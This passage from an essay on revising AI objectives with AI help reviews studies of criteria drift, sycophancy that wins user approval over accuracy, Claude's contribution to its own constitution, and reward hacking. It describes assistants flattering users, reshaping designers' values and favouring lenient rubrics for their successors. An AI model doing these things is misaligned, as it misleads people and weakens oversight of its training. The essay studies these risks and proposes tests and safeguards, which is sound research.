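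Shi and Knox prove results about the second and third steps but have not tested the procedure with people. The first step still depends on the designer thinking of well-being. The second needs a causal map, and nobody has one for a community's well-being. In the third, every answer permanently excludes some weights, so one careless answer can exclude the right ones. The procedure also assumes that the designer would give the same answers a week later.

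### Criteria that change as people grade

There is some evidence that they wouldn't. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), nine practitioners used an assistant called EvalGen to write automatic checks for the outputs of another AI system, which extracted the names of well-known people and organizations from tweets. EvalGen suggested criteria, wrote several versions of a check for each one, and kept the version that best matched the participant's thumbs-up and thumbs-down grades.

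Eight of the nine participants were pleased with the suggested criteria. But once they started grading, five wanted to add criteria because they had come across new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. Two of them had required every extracted name to be a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs they wanted to require this only of most names. One participant gave a bad grade to an output they didn't think was bad, to be consistent with earlier grades. When asked whether the finished checks matched their grades, participants answered from 1 to 6 on a seven-point scale.

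The researchers call this criteria drift. They doubt more time would have ended it, because participants were adapting their criteria to the outputs they saw. If so, the preferences someone recorded before a revision can't be the standard for judging it, since revision is useful partly because it helps people discover what they want.

Drift can also mean settling for less. The participants who moved from "every" to "most" may have realized that their rule was too strict, or they may have lowered it to match what the system could do. Their grades would look the same either way. Similarly, a feed team that reads angry posts all day could come to see them as normal, even if no assistant argued for it.

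### When help changes the standard

An AI assistant makes this problem worse, because it can make an objective look better by changing what people want. In the recommender example, the feed ends up providing only revenue and engagement quality, which gives a utility of 14.1 out of a possible 20, or 71 percent. If an assistant persuades the designers that diversity and well-being matter only a tenth as much as they had thought, the best possible utility under their new values falls to 14.2. The same feed, with the same objective, now reaches more than 99 percent of that, so the designers are much more satisfied.

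In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) show how poorly approval can track reliability. They made four versions of an assistant by giving one language model different instructions. One version put accuracy before agreement, one was mildly sycophantic, one was strongly sycophantic, and one had no extra instructions. They tested how often each version still gave the right answer after a simulated user repeatedly pushed a wrong one. Then 200 people each discussed policy questions, including whether social media companies should moderate content more strongly, with one of the versions, and another 198 each used one to get feedback on emails they had written.

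| Version | Correct under pressure | Discussions that changed the person's opinion rating | Discussions that lowered their confidence | Average improvement in emails (0–5 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 81.9% | 36.1% | 13.9% | 0.34 |
| No extra instructions | 59.6% | 37.7% | 3.6% | 0.29 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | 35.7% | 7.0% | 0.32 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | 38.9% | 9.7% | 0.24 |

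People who discussed policy with the accuracy-first version rated it less respectful and less satisfying than users of the other three versions rated theirs. Its average satisfaction rating was 3.76 out of 5, compared with 4.41 for the version without extra instructions. AI grading showed no significant difference in the quality of the final emails. A company that chose its revision assistant by user satisfaction would therefore probably reject the most reliable of the four, and might see no drop in quality to alert it to the mistake.

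Naveed and Fain can't compare approval and quality for the same conversations because different people took part in the two studies. Participants may also have disliked the accuracy-first version's tone more than its disagreement. People changed their opinion ratings in more than a third of discussions with either version, but no comparison group considered the questions without an AI, so we don't know how much of this the assistants caused. Naveed and Fain do cite earlier experiments in which sycophantic political conversations made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain.

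Some changes of mind are improvements, so it goes too far to conclude that assisted revision has no fixed standard to serve, or that an assistant's success at satisfying people is no evidence of good help. If a team learns from an assistant that its feed makes heavy users lose sleep, and then decides to care about sleep, the assistant has helped. The practical problem is to distinguish such changes from the effects of pressure or flattery.

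Tying each change to concrete cases would help. If an assistant recommends giving diversity less weight, the team can look at the resulting feeds and decide whether it still agrees. EvalGen's users refined their criteria this way, by grading examples. But an assistant that picks the examples could show only the feeds that support its advice, so the team should draw some of them at random.

A second assistant that argues against the change would make selective evidence easier to spot. Debate has helped people with factual questions, but if both assistants share an assumption about what a feed is for, neither will challenge it. Copies of the same model are especially likely to share such an assumption.

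People can also reconsider after some time away from the assistant. A change made under momentary pressure may not last a month, whereas one based on learning something probably will. Waiting prolongs any damage the old objective is doing, and it doesn't help if the assistant has changed people's minds permanently. A team could add a safeguard that takes little effort by writing down its trade-offs before it asks for help, then scoring the revised objective against both the old and the new values. If the two scores differ, as they would in the recommender example, someone who hasn't spoken to the assistant could investigate why. None of the user studies has tested these safeguards on objectives.

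### Claude as a contributor to its own constitution

In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution explaining how its Claude models should act and why. The company uses the text in training, so it serves as a written objective. Its list of contributors includes several Claude models alongside Anthropic employees. It is therefore a prominent real case of assisted revision, in which AI systems helped write principles that will shape their successors.

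Anthropic says it asked Claude models for feedback on the constitution, but the company decided what the text would say. The constitution says Anthropic does not treat Claude's endorsement as strong evidence that the text is right, because training on the text influences that endorsement. Anthropic still wants to know where Claude disagrees, and says its decisions could change as a result.

People revising objectives with a model's help should treat its endorsements and objections differently. Suppose training makes a model so agreeable that it endorses 95 percent of good drafts and 90 percent of bad ones. Its endorsement is then weak evidence that a draft is good. But it objects to 5 percent of good drafts and 10 percent of bad ones, so an objection is twice as likely if the draft is bad. People should therefore take objections seriously, even though most drafts, including most bad ones,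 won't receive any.

To judge how much influence the models had, outsiders would need more than a list of contributors. They would need to know what the models proposed, which proposals the authors accepted, and why they rejected the rest. Outsiders could then check whether the accepted changes mainly clarified what Anthropic already wanted or altered what it wanted. Changes that altered what Anthropic wanted deserve more scrutiny, but outsiders can't identify them from the finished document alone.

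### An assistant with a stake in the result

Claude's case differs from a user's chat with a writing assistant because the advice may affect the models that give it, or models that closely resemble them. An assistant in this position could favor principles that are easy to satisfy or that leave its own behavior unchanged. It could do so without a secret plan, since training that rewards a model for high scores could also make it more inclined to recommend criteria on which models like it score well.

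*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes language models as aggressive reward seekers when they write rewards for other systems. It predicts that better automated reward design will widen the gap between high scores and natural behavior unless natural behavior becomes part of the objective or the feedback. The paper's experiments did not test this hypothesis.

People revise an objective so that the behavior they want gets high scores. A model that puts reward ahead of what those people want would give poor advice on the revision. However, a model could seek reward on a task and still criticize a rubric honestly.

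Researchers could test this by asking a model to criticize the same flawed rubric many times, sometimes telling it that the rubric will be used to train its successor and sometimes that it is for an unrelated model. If the model reports fewer flaws in the first case, its stake is affecting its advice. Researchers don't need to know which values are correct to run this test, because the rubric is the same in both cases and they can plant the flaws themselves. A company could also avoid part of the problem by getting criticism from another developer's model, although models from different companies may still have learned similar habits.

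### Whether a new text makes a new system

Even a perfect revision of a written objective accomplishes nothing if the system doesn't learn it. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the system pursues the new proxy as soon as the person writes it. With a language model, developers have to train the model to follow the revised text, and it may learn something narrower than the text says.

The same objective can also produce different behavior when the training method changes. Besides observing experts, Booth and colleagues trained agents in their grid world on thousands of reward functions, varying the learning algorithm and its settings. Some reward functions produced good agents in one setup and poor ones in another, and a reward function's rank in one setup usually predicted its rank in the others poorly. A team that changes its training method may therefore have to revise an objective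 that used to work.

Written instructions can work better in one situation than in another. The accuracy-first assistant that Naveed and Fain tested usually kept to a right answer under pressure, but it still tended to praise work more when a user claimed to like it. An AI judge compared its feedback with and without that claim. When the two differed, the feedback with the claim was more positive 65 percent of the time, where about 50 percent would mean the claim had no effect. Without the extra instructions, the figure was 95 percent. The instructions were given only in the prompt, but a model trained on a written text could be just as uneven.

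A team can easily miss this if it tests too narrowly. Suppose it revises a rubric after a bad election night, trains its system on more election nights, and tests it on another. Good results would suggest that the revision worked, even though the system might have learned only how to handle election nights.

Revisers therefore have to check the trained system as well as the text, in situations not used in the revision or the training. If the system fails, they have to work out whether the objective was wrong or the system never learned it, because rewriting a good objective would not fix a training failure.
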